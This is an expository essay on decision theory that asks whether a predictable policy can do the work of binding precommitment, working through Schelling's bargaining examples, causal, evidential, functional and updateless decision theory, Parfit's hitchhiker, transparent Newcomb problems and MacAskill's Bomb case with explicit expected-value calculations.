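# Whether predictable decision policies can replace precommitment in bargaining and cooperation

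## Binding commitments and predictable policies

An agent makes a binding commitment, or precommitment, when she removes some of her own later options or makes them so unattractive that she won't choose them. Since the 1950s, game theorists have treated such commitments as a source of bargaining power and a requirement for many kinds of cooperation. A borrower who signs an enforceable contract gets a loan that she might not get on good intentions alone. A general who burns the bridge behind his army may cause the enemy to withdraw.

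The contract and the burnt bridge help because the lender and the enemy learn what the other side will do and act on that knowledge. Some decision theorists, who study how a single agent ought to choose, conclude from this that an agent whose conduct others can already foresee might get the same benefit without a contract or a burnt bridge. She would only have to act as she would have wished to commit herself to act. Defenders of two related theories, functional decision theory and updateless decision theory, hold that a rational agent does this. Judging whether she can requires knowing what a binding commitment achieves.

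### Why fewer options can help

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of commitment in bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who would accept much less if pressed. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale. Each also knows that the other would concede rather than lose the deal, so neither can credibly hold out for a particular price. The buyer can say that he will not pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him.

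Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. His announcement is now true, and the seller must either take $16,000 or keep the house.

The bet makes the buyer worse off in every outcome where he pays more than $16,000 and better off in none. He profits only because the seller responds to it. Schelling put the general point as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

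Such devices can be fragile. The seller might offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. The bet then only shifts the seller's bargaining from the buyer to the third person.

Threats and promises raise a further difficulty because they concern acts that the speaker will not want to carry out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) used "threat" only for a declaration that one will do something in a given situation that one would clearly prefer not to do if the situation arose. Telling a trespasser that one will shoot is a threat in this sense, while telling him that one will call the police is a warning, since one would want to call them.

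One of Schelling's games shows why a bare threat isn't credible. Column moves first and picks I or II, and Row then answers with i or ii. If Column picks I, the answer i gives Row 1 and Column 2, while ii gives both of them 0. If Column picks II, Row answers i, Column gets 1, and Row does better than she could after I. To deter Column from picking I, Row announces that she will answer it with ii. If Column believed her, he would pick II to get 1 rather than 0. But he can see that once he has picked I, Row will answer i to get 1 rather than 0, so he picks I. Threatening a harsher punishment would not help Row, because Column doubts that she would inflict it at all.

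Promises fail for the same reason. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but cannot count on the man's silence. Both want the promise of silence to hold, but the prisoner cannot make it binding, because once free he will have every reason to talk. Schelling observed that corporations count the right to be sued among their legal privileges. The right is useful to them because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued.

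A large enough penalty for backing out fixes both cases. Row would need a penalty greater than 1 for answering I with i, so that she would prefer the 0 she gets from carrying out her threat. Schelling says she must attach the penalty "voluntarily, irreversibly, and visibly".

### What a commitment does, and what could replace it

The commitments in these examples have three separate effects. Most obviously, they fix later behaviour, so a buyer who has made the bet really will refuse to pay $17,000.

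A binding commitment also lets the other side know that the committed party has given up an option. Schelling called a buyer's commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it. A buyer who secretly bet that he wouldn't pay as much as $17,000 would give up his chance of buying at that price and gain nothing in exchange.

Finally, the commitment determines which side must adapt. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The buyer wins by saying "$16,000, cross my heart", unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". The first firm offer ends the bargaining because the other party can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by mail and their binding letters cross in the mail, there is no sale.

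What matters here is the order in which the parties fix their rules of conduct, which may differ from the order in which they act. Row's threat is about what she will do after Column moves, but if it binds her, Column must take it into account when choosing. Row is fixing a policy rather than a single act. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation an agent might face.

If nothing binds the agent, something else has to produce each of these effects. The penalty must be replaced by follow-through, which means doing what the policy prescribes when the moment comes, even if another act would then give a better outcome. Legibility, the degree to which others can tell from what they observe how the agent will act, must replace the visible contract. When the other party makes an explicit prediction, legibility can be measured by predictor accuracy, written p, the probability that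 the prediction is correct. People fall well short of p = 1. The forum essay *Precommitments* quotes the philosopher David Gauthier, who called people translucent: others can make out their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". A policy is predictable when it is legible enough for others to base their own choices on it, though nothing holds the agent to it.

The third effect, order, has no obvious substitute in the agent's character. Even if she is perfectly steadfast and transparent, she may meet someone equally so who wants the opposite outcome.

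Follow-through, legibility and order can each be missing while the others are present. A prisoner who would keep silent after his release stays locked up if the kidnapper cannot tell that he would, because his policy lacks legibility. A prisoner whose face shows that he will talk lacks follow-through, so he stays locked up too, and he cannot bluff. Order is missing when a buyer who will not pay more than $16,000 for a house meets a seller who will not take less than $19,000. Each can see that the other will not move, and there is no sale. They may also be in a commitment race, in which each party gains by fixing its policy before it learns the other's.

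### Three theories and a pair of twins

Whether a rational agent can follow through without a binding commitment depends on what rational choice is, and decision theorists disagree about that. Their standard test cases include versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which an agent plays against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The payoffs are in dollars, which stand for everything each of them cares about.

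| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

In ordinary game theory, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only her own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain $1,000 by defecting while the other cooperates.

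Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed what others have already predicted or done. An agent who follows it reasons that her act cannot affect her twin's choice. If q is the probability she gives to her twin's cooperating, cooperation has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and defection has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher, whatever q is. She therefore defects, her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. Even if she is certain that her twin will defect too, she still holds that nothing she does now could change that.

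Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. Because the twins reason alike, if she learned that she had cooperated, she would infer that her twin had too and expect $1,000,000. If she learned that she had defected, she would expect only $1,000, so she cooperates.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that gives the best result, taking into account every place that procedure is run or predicted. She regards the other player as running the same procedure. If its output is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000; if it is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore chooses "cooperate". The evidential reasoner compares the same two sums and also cooperates, but for a different reason.

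In other cases, it matters why two choices are expected to match. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators. If one adds 6288 and 1048 and shows 7336, a second working calculator given the same sum will also show 7336, although neither influences the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two events when both depend on the output of the same procedure, as an act and an accurate prediction of that act do. It does not hold between the colours of two calculators that both happen to be pink, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

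FDT agents consider only connections like the one between two calculators computing the same function, along with ordinary causal connections, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a special case. EDT agents will also act on a correlation that reflects neither kind of connection. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that evidential reasoners let spurious correlations guide their decisions, while causal reasoners dismiss as spurious some correlations that should guide them.

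FDT requires asking what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different output. But if a procedure yields "cooperate" on a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so supposing that it yields "defect" means supposing an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Levinstein and Soares add that a full theory would need a measure of how similar two procedures are. The twin case hides both difficulties by stipulating that the two reason alike, but the difficulties remain for players who merely resemble each other.

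### Choosing a policy before looking

The twins observe nothing before they choose, but commitments usually matter most after an agent has learned something, such as that her threat has failed or that she has received what she promised to pay for. At that point, following through seems to bring her only a loss. She can avoid this conclusion only if she does not judge the act from her current position.

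In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give a numerical example, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an agent faces two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected her to take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise it is empty. If she sees that it is full, she takes both boxes if she is a causal reasoner, because the million is already there and the other box adds $1,000. She also takes both if she is an evidential reasoner, because her choice gives her no new evidence about a box whose contents she can already see.

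Agents of this sort, however, rarely see a full box. They find $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1,001,000 in the other 1%, for an average of $11,000. An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind when the box is full gets $1,000,000 in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, the predictor errs and she takes the $1,000 because the box is empty, so her average is $990,010. Before the prediction, agents of the first sort would all gladly bind themselves to take only the full box.

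Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, builds the same choice into the agent's reasoning. The agent chooses the policy that looks best given her beliefs before any observations, then follows it whatever she observes. The agent who sees the full box leaves the $1,000 because that policy would have served her best across everything she might have seen.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that this requires the agent both to evaluate whole policies instead of single acts and to stop conditioning on what she has observed. If she compares policies but still takes the full box as given, she will pick one that has her take both boxes.

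They also separate this property, updatelessness, from subjunctive dependence. An agent can have either one without the other, as their comparison of theories shows:

| Theory | Two transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both | defects |
| EDT | takes both | cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | takes only the $1,000,000 | defects |
| FDT | takes only the $1,000,000 | cooperates |

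The agent in the updateless CDT row keeps to the policy she would have bound herself to, because she sees that this policy causes the predictor's forecast. She still defects against her twin, because she does not cause her twin's policy. Updatelessness makes an agent follow through on her policy, while subjunctive dependence gives her a reason to treat another party's choice as varying with her own when no causal link connects them.

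MacDermott and colleagues present FDT as combining the two. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that the agent chooses among policies in their preferred version of FDT. The difference between FDT and UDT is harder to state precisely because neither has a complete formal definition, but MacDermott and colleagues judge that both rest on the same intended notion of dependence.

### The claim

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents have "no need for ratification procedures or binding precommitments", because they can adopt the best predisposition on the spot. (Ratification is a check, which some evidential theorists add, that an act still looks best once the agent is sure of doing it.) An FDT agent works out what she would have wanted to bind herself to and does it, even if she never foresaw the situation, set up a commitment device or made a vow.

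Commitment is difficult for two causal reasoners in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because if one bound herself to cooperate and let the other know, the other would defect and collect $1,001,000. Schelling noted that in games like this, when the players move simultaneously, both must be able to make enforceable promises. Two FDT agents each get the $1,000,000 that such promises would have secured, without needing promises or a court to enforce them.

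However, this case is an easy test of the claim. The problem states that each agent knows how the other reasons, so neither has to show the other how it reasons. There is also only one policy, and it suits both agents, so they do not have to settle whose policy comes first. On its face, the claim is about follow-through and much less about the other two effects of a commitment.

Whether FDT agents silently precommit is largely a question of definition. In the comments under *Precommitments*, one reader held that such an agent solves problems of this kind without precommitment in the usual sense, but allowed that precommitment could be called "baked into" the theory everywhere. The essayist replied that such an agent succeeds precisely because she has a greater power to precommit. On the definition used here, a binding commitment removes an option or attaches a penalty to it. The FDT agent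 in front of the full box could take the extra $1,000 without penalty, but she leaves it. Calling her disposition a commitment does not settle whether leaving the money can be rational.

Reputation is easy to confuse with predictability, but the two are different. Schelling remarked that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has future accidents to consider. He also described two people who are each willing to give $1,000,000 to the Red Cross if the other does. Each fears that the other will cheat, so they divide the sum into many small gifts and take turns, and neither risks more than one instalment. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. Cheating today causes the loss of tomorrow's cooperation, so she cooperates if that loss outweighs the gain. On an instalment that both know to be the last, with nobody watching,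 she no longer has that reason. The FDT agent claims to have a reason to cooperate even then, so only cases with no audience and no future can distinguish the two explanations.

Philosophers who work on temptation and self-control have had a similar argument about follow-through, in cases without predictors or twins. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* contrasts precommitment devices, which prevent or heavily penalize abandoning a plan, with resoluteness, a willingness to stick to the plan even when it conflicts with what one now prefers. A suitable device may be hard to identify or obtain, and a procrastinator can put off looking for one. Andreou suggests that if resoluteness can be rational, using a device may be a needlessly roundabout way to follow through, and people might need devices only to make up for an irrational lack of resolve.

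Her resolute agent has a plan and keeps to it, while the FDT agent may never have made one and asks only what it would have planned. The FDT agent therefore doesn't need to think ahead, but this matters in bargaining because other people have no plan to inspect. They have to predict what the agent will do from what they can learn about how it reasons, and it benefits only to the extent that they predict correctly.

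## Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver predicts whether she will be paid

A traveller who can pay for a rescue only afterwards will get it only if the driver expects him to pay. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described such a traveller in *Reasons and Persons*. The man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver there, a stranger. He cannot pay her on the spot, so he promises her a great reward once she has driven him home.

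Parfit adds that the man is transparent, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. The man is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night. If he had been disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him, she would have taken him home.

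Parfit argues that the man cannot get the ride by simply deciding to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man could make the decision only if he believed he would keep to it, and Parfit supposes he would believe this only if it were true. He would then no longer be someone who is never self-denying.

Parfit used the story to examine the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational aim is for his own life to go as well as possible. The traveller does worse because he never acts against that aim. Parfit denied that this refutes the theory, since anyone who accepts it has reason to make himself trustworthy if he can. But the theory also implies that paying the driver is irrational, because it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. A follower of the theory would therefore treat his character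 as something to change in advance, much as Schelling's buyer changes his incentives with a bet. An FDT agent, by contrast, regards the payment itself as the rational thing to do.

### The case with numbers

In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, the traveller is dying in the desert, and being left there would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach the city. She can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

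When a causal reasoner reaches the city, he has already had the ride, so paying would cost him $1,000 and bring him nothing, and he will not pay. He already knows this in the desert, so if he promises to pay, he is lying, and the driver has a 99% chance of noticing.

An evidential reasoner will not pay either, although he cooperated with his twin in the prisoner's dilemma. There, his choice was evidence about his twin's choice, which he did not yet know. In the city, he already knows that the driver brought him, so paying would be evidence only that he was $1,000 poorer. He knows in the desert that he will not pay. Both reasoners have an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

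An FDT agent asks what his decision procedure should output for the situation "I have arrived in the city". He counts the driver's reading of him among the things that depend on the answer:

- If the output is "pay", his promise is honest. With probability 0.99 she believes him and he loses $1,000, and with probability 0.01 she wrongly disbelieves him and he loses $1,000,000. His expected loss is $990 + $10,000 = $10,990.
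- If the output is "refuse", his promise is a lie. With probability 0.99 she leaves him to die, and with probability 0.01 he rides for nothing. His expected loss is $990,000.

The hitchhiker therefore pays. When he gets to the city, he makes the same comparison and reaches the same answer. He still considers the driver's prediction after he is safe, because he is choosing the output of the decision procedure that she tried to predict in the desert.

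The driver detects lies, which is not quite the same as predicting what the traveller will do. A causal reasoner who sincerely but wrongly believed that he would pay could pass her test and then keep the money. Parfit rules this out by assuming that the man's belief about himself must be true. Yudkowsky and Soares rule it out by assuming that their agents are clever enough to know what they would do on arrival. Without one of these assumptions, the traveller would do better by deceiving himself than by being trustworthy.

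### How accurate the driver must be

Suppose that the driver is right with probability p about both kinds of traveller, those who would pay and those who would not. A traveller who would pay has an expected loss of p(1,000) + (1 − p)(1,000,000). For one who would refuse, it is p(1,000,000). Paying is the better policy when

1,000p + 1,000,000 − 1,000,000p < 1,000,000p,

which simplifies to 1,000,000 < 1,999,000p, or p > 0.50025 approximately.

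So the driver only has to be very slightly more accurate than a coin flip, because the fare is a thousandth of what the ride is worth. If the ride is worth V and the fare is c, paying is the better policy when the driver's accuracy p is greater than V / (2V − c). A fare of $500,000 would require an accuracy of about 67%, and a fare of $900,000 about 91%. When the driver is 99% accurate, the traveller's best policy is to pay any fare up to about $989,900. The example stipulates a fare of $1,000 without explaining why the driver doesn't ask for more.

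The threshold in Newcomb's problem depends on the stakes in a similar way. In the ordinary version, the agent cannot see what is in the large box and chooses between taking that box alone and taking both boxes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning programs on this problem with an imperfect predictor and only $1 in the visible box. Taking both boxes was optimal when the predictor was less than 55% accurate. A $10 prize in the large box would give that threshold.

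The source of the driver's accuracy also matters. Suppose 70% of stranded travellers pay, and the driver, knowing this, gives all of them a lift. Her predictions are correct 70% of the time, far above the threshold. But each traveller would get a ride whatever he intended to do, so paying would only lose him $1,000. An FDT agent therefore has no reason to pay in this case, unless enough other travellers reason as he does that their shared policy changes the driver's expectations.

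*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes predictors in Newcomb's problem who sort people into categories and forecast from the category, including an "impersonal" version in which every participant gets the same prediction. It notes that Yudkowsky and Soares appear to assume a very different method when they say FDT recommends taking one box. They do describe a predictor that builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behaviour.

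Let a be the probability that the driver believes a traveller who would pay, and b the probability that she believes one who would not. The expected losses are 1,000,000 − 999,000a for paying and 1,000,000 − 1,000,000b for refusing, so paying is better only if a is more than about 1.001 times b. A driver who takes everybody has a = b = 1, so she does not meet this condition despite her good record. The traveller needs a driver whose forecast would have been different if his policy had been different.

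### What a binding device would still add

Suppose the traveller can bind himself free of charge in a way that the driver can verify, for instance with an irrevocable order to his bank. She then takes him for certain, and he loses exactly $1,000. A traveller who would always pay but has no such device loses 1,000p + 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars on average. The device would therefore still be worth the difference, (1 − p)(999,000) dollars, to him.

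| Driver's accuracy | Expected loss if he would refuse | Expected loss if he would pay | What the device would still save the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $600,000 | $400,600 | $399,600 |
| 70% | $700,000 | $300,700 | $299,700 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $100,900 | $99,900 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $10,990 | $9,990 |
| 99.9% | $999,000 | $1,999 | $999 |

If the driver predicts with 99% accuracy, the device would be worth $989,000 to a traveller who would otherwise refuse to pay. Adopting a policy of paying would be worth $979,010 to him, about 99% as much, without a device. At 70% accuracy, the policy would be worth only about 57% as much as the device. Even at 99% accuracy, a traveller who is certain to pay should be willing to spend up to $9,990 on a device, nearly ten times the fare.

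This remaining value comes entirely from honest travellers whom the driver wrongly disbelieves, not from any weakness in their resolve. It equals (1 − a)(999,000), which does not depend on b, so a driver who became better at catching liars but no better at recognising honest people would not reduce it. Each extra percentage point in the probability of being believed is worth $9,990 to a traveller who would pay. He therefore has reason to look for references, witnesses or anything else that makes him easier to read, whereas a traveller who would refuse benefits from hiding his intentions.

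The 70% case comes from Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which also describes what he calls "costless commitment". Topper observes that a causal reasoner stuck in the desert would like to bind himself, but that real ways of doing so make him accept a penalty merely to have fewer options. Without that penalty, commitment would not be a problem. An FDT agent pays the driver because he thinks that paying is best, so he has no contrary inclination for a device to overcome. When he faces an accurate predictor, he treats his decision process as no less visible than a public commitment and chooses accordingly.

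Topper compares the effect to a reputation that works immediately. A traveller's willingness to cheat the driver in town has already made her less willing to help him in the desert, even though they will never meet again.

He qualifies this by saying, "In reality, this is a matter of degree." The more predictive power the other party has, the better this kind of commitment works. In the table, at 70% accuracy, the FDT traveller's commitment is free only in the sense that he doesn't have to buy a device, and he is still $299,700 worse off on average than he would be with a free, verifiable one.

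In this case, a predictable policy of paying ensures that the traveller pays after the rescue, just as a commitment device would. It also shows the driver in advance that the traveller will pay, as far as her predictions are accurate. A commitment can also settle whose policy comes first, but that question hardly arises here because the driver has named her price, both parties prefer the trip at that price to no trip, and the traveller has no rival demand to make.

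### The same structure with two boxes

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which appeared above with an average of $990,010 for one kind of agent and $11,000 for the other, comes from Drescher (2006), in *Good and real*. Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the $1,000 behind in this problem precisely equivalent to paying the driver. The outcomes match one for one:

| In the desert | Loss | In front of the boxes | Winnings |
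|---|---|---|---|
| He gets the ride and pays | $1,000 | She sees a full box and leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| He gets the ride and keeps the fare | $0 | She sees a full box and takes both | $1,001,000 |
| The driver leaves him | $1,000,000 | She sees an empty box and takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

In every row, the winnings equal $1,001,000 minus the hitchhiker's loss. The two policies therefore differ by $979,010 at 99% accuracy in both problems, and the better policy changes at an accuracy of about 0.50025 in both.

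The predictor, like the driver, responds to the agent's policy rather than to her act. It forecasts only what she would do if she saw that the large box was full. If she finds the box empty and takes the $1,000, her choice does not show whether the forecast was right, just as leaving a man in the desert does not show whether he would have paid.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an FDT agent who already sees that the large box is full. They write q for the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw it empty. Her expected winnings are $990,000 + $10q if her procedure's output for a full box is "leave the $1,000", and $10,010 + $990q if it is "take both". With q = 1, these are the two averages given above. The first is far larger for any q, so she leaves the $1,000.

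This calculation is odd because, when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the large box is probably empty, although she can see the million in it. MacDermott and colleagues attribute her choice to updatelessness alone. The same explanation fits the hitchhiker, because his disposition affects what the driver sees in his face through ordinary causation. So his case does not depend on the most disputed part of FDT, its reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

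Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, also treats the two problems as having the same form. He writes that in both, evidential and causal reasoners fail to commit to a choice that is suboptimal on its own but part of an optimal policy.

Many people nevertheless think that one should pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is due to how the two problems are described. Newcomb's problem draws attention to money lying in a box, while the hitchhiker problem draws attention to dying in the desert, and cheating the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That conclusion also weakens the hitchhiker problem's support for FDT. If people approve of paying because they value gratitude or honesty, a causal reasoner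 with the same values would pay too, since the dollar figures are meant to include everything the agent cares about. The case distinguishes the theories only for a traveller who values keeping his word at less than $1,000.

### Three arguments for acting as one would have committed to act

Because intuition does little to settle the question, Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see that the other box is full. The same arguments support paying the driver.

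Causal and evidential reasoners would both precommit to taking only the full box if given notice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had.

Their second example shows that a causal reasoner would not want to bind himself in response to every correlation. In it, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. The reasoner would bind himself to take one box before a predictor made its forecast, because that would raise his chance of getting the million. He would not bother to bind himself against smoking, because that would not reduce his chance of cancer. Acting as one would have committed to act therefore does not require giving up harmless pleasures just because they are correlated with something bad.

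The argument has considerable appeal outside academic decision theory. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that when he taught the ordinary version of Newcomb's Problem to undergraduates, few of those who favoured taking one box did so on evidential grounds. After some discussion, many agreed that their commitment-based reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent.

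A causal theorist will reject the step from binding oneself to acting as if bound. A device that the traveller sets up in the desert causes the driver to take him, but handing over $1,000 in the city does not, because she has already driven him there. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the result and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another. They reply that a correct theory of rational choice should imply that agents ought to use it, whereas CDT implies that agents should stop following it before their next such problem. Parfit's treatment of the Self-interest Theory contradicts this requirement. He holds that a theory can recommend that people acquire a different disposition without failing in its own terms, since the harm comes from a disposition that the theory never told them to have.

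Yudkowsky and Soares also object on practical grounds that commitments made case by case need foresight and often money. According to the forum essay *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an evidential reasoner must both fully understand the situation and have a chance to bind herself before she sees what the boxes contain. A man whose car has just broken down is unlikely to have prepared a contract. The objection is much weaker against Parfit's remedy, because someone who has made himself generally trustworthy is ready for drivers he never expected to meet.

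The argument from the value of information relies on a familiar economic principle that a fully rational agent should never expect to be made worse off by learning something. An evidential reasoner violates this principle when the boxes are transparent. If she can see what they contain, she takes both, and because the predictor foresees this, she averages $11,000. If she wore a blindfold and the predictor knew it, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take only the large box and average $990,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An FDT agent would make the same choice with or without the blindfold, so she has no reason to buy it.

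This is a good argument against EDT, but it does not apply to CDT. A causal reasoner takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them, so she averages $11,000 either way and would not pay a cent for the blindfold. The principle is also most convincing when a person decides alone and nothing around her responds to how she would use what she learns. Here the predictor does respond. A defender of EDT could say that the evidential reasoner loses money because someone has forecast her reaction to the information, so her loss does not show that she uses it wrongly.

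Yudkowsky and Soares think their third argument, from utility, gives the other arguments their force. FDT agents nearly always find a full box, unlike followers of the other two theories, who nearly always find an empty one. They say anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter was an FDT agent, so it would be strange if another theory were the correct account of rationality. If binding oneself were important for getting more utility, Yudkowsky and Soares would plausibly endorse that too.

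Causal theorists have long answered that such problems reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a problem can be constructed to reward anything. A predictor might give prizes to people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and nobody would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically. But they distinguish rewarding a way of deciding from rewarding an expected act. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably leaves the $1,000, whatever her reasons. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem, and they report finding no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

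They have no exact definition of fairness. For example, if a game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though the penalty depends only on acts. The hitchhiker problem does not seem to raise this worry, because the driver wants $1,000 and would give a ride to someone who pays out of honour or habit as readily as to someone who has studied decision theory.

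The figures are not in dispute. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem as the optimal policy when judged beforehand (ex ante), and CDT's advice as suboptimal by that standard. In a review of the FDT paper, Schwarz calls it standard lore that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. A causal theorist can therefore be glad that her daughter is an FDT agent, as she might be glad that her daughter is trustworthy, and still think that the daughter makes a mistake each time she pays.

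The disagreement is over which travellers to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares average over everyone stranded in the desert, and find that payers do far better. Those who object that paying is irrational once in town compare only the travellers who have arrived. In that group, refusers are $1,000 richer than payers, but if the driver is 99% accurate, a payer is 99 times as likely to reach town.

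## The visible bomb, where keeping to the policy has become a loss

The hitchhiker who pays the driver $1,000 in town has at least had the ride that his policy got him. But a policy that is best on average can fail in a particular case, and following it then leaves the agent worse off with nothing in return. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes such a case, which he calls Bomb.

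An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to forecast her choice. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if the forecast was "right" and put nothing there if it was "left". Her forecasts are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. In a note she left behind, the predictor wrote that she had forecast "right".

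The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again. She has no reputation to protect, and keeping to her policy cannot influence anyone. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent still takes the left box and dies.

### What each policy costs

Let V be the value of the agent's life in dollars. If her policy is to take the left box even when she sees a bomb in it, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she loses nothing. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ times, and then she dies, so her expected loss is V/10²⁴. If her policy is to take the right box when she sees a bomb, she almost always sees one and pays $100. Taking the left box is the better policy when V/10²⁴ < 100, or V < 10²⁶.

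A sum of $10²⁶ is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Someone who puts no finite price on her life would still prefer the right box, but she would have trouble explaining why she ever drives across town to save $100, since driving carries a small risk of death.

The result depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. If the agent values her life at $10 million, taking the left box is the better policy only when the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions. If the predictor erred once in a hundred, like the driver in the desert, taking the left box would be the better policy only for someone who valued her life at less than $9,900.

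These sums assume that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments on MacAskill's critique that the description leaves this open, because it does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty left box, the agent can do better with a policy that depends on what she finds:

| Policy | Expected loss if the predictor asks what she would do on seeing a bomb | Expected loss if the predictor asks what she would do on seeing an empty left box |
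|---|---|---|
| Left whatever she sees | V/10²⁴ | V/10²⁴ |
| Left if it is empty, right if it holds a bomb | just under $100 | $100/10²⁴ |
| Right whatever she sees | $100 | $100 |

In the last column, the middle policy is best for anyone who values her life at more than $100, so FDT and its critics agree that she should avoid the bomb. They disagree only about the other version. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), rewrote the case so that the predictor explicitly forecasts the response to a visible bomb. (LessWrong is a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of FDT and UDT.)

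### Whether the earlier calculation still gives her a reason

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act that brings her most. The agent in Bomb can see that she will die if she takes one box and lose only $100 if she takes the other, so on this principle she should pay the $100, as causal and evidential reasoners both do.

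The same principle counts against paying the driver, since the hitchhiker in town knows what paying will cost him and that it will bring him nothing. Anyone who thinks that he should pay and that she should avoid the bomb needs some other way to distinguish the cases.

Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, compared the agent in Bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and loses. Losing does not show that the gambler was wrong to accept the bet, even if it looks foolish afterwards. Demski thinks we should judge a choice by the expected value of the policy behind it, using the problem's stated probabilities from before the agent looks.

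MacAskill doubted this standard. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Judging by her earlier beliefs would seem to favour avocado. Demski replied that it does not, because a policy can assign different acts to different discoveries, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy all along. Following such a policy usually amounts to ordinary learning from experience. The two lead to different choices only in special cases, such as when someone predicts what the agent would do.

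This is a good answer to the sandwich example, but the gambler comparison is weaker. The gambler has already placed his bet and can now only refuse to pay, which someone can usually prevent, while the agent in Bomb can still take the right box. Demski gives a good argument that the agent's policy was worth having, but that gives her a reason to die only if the fact that a policy was worth having is itself a reason to follow it.

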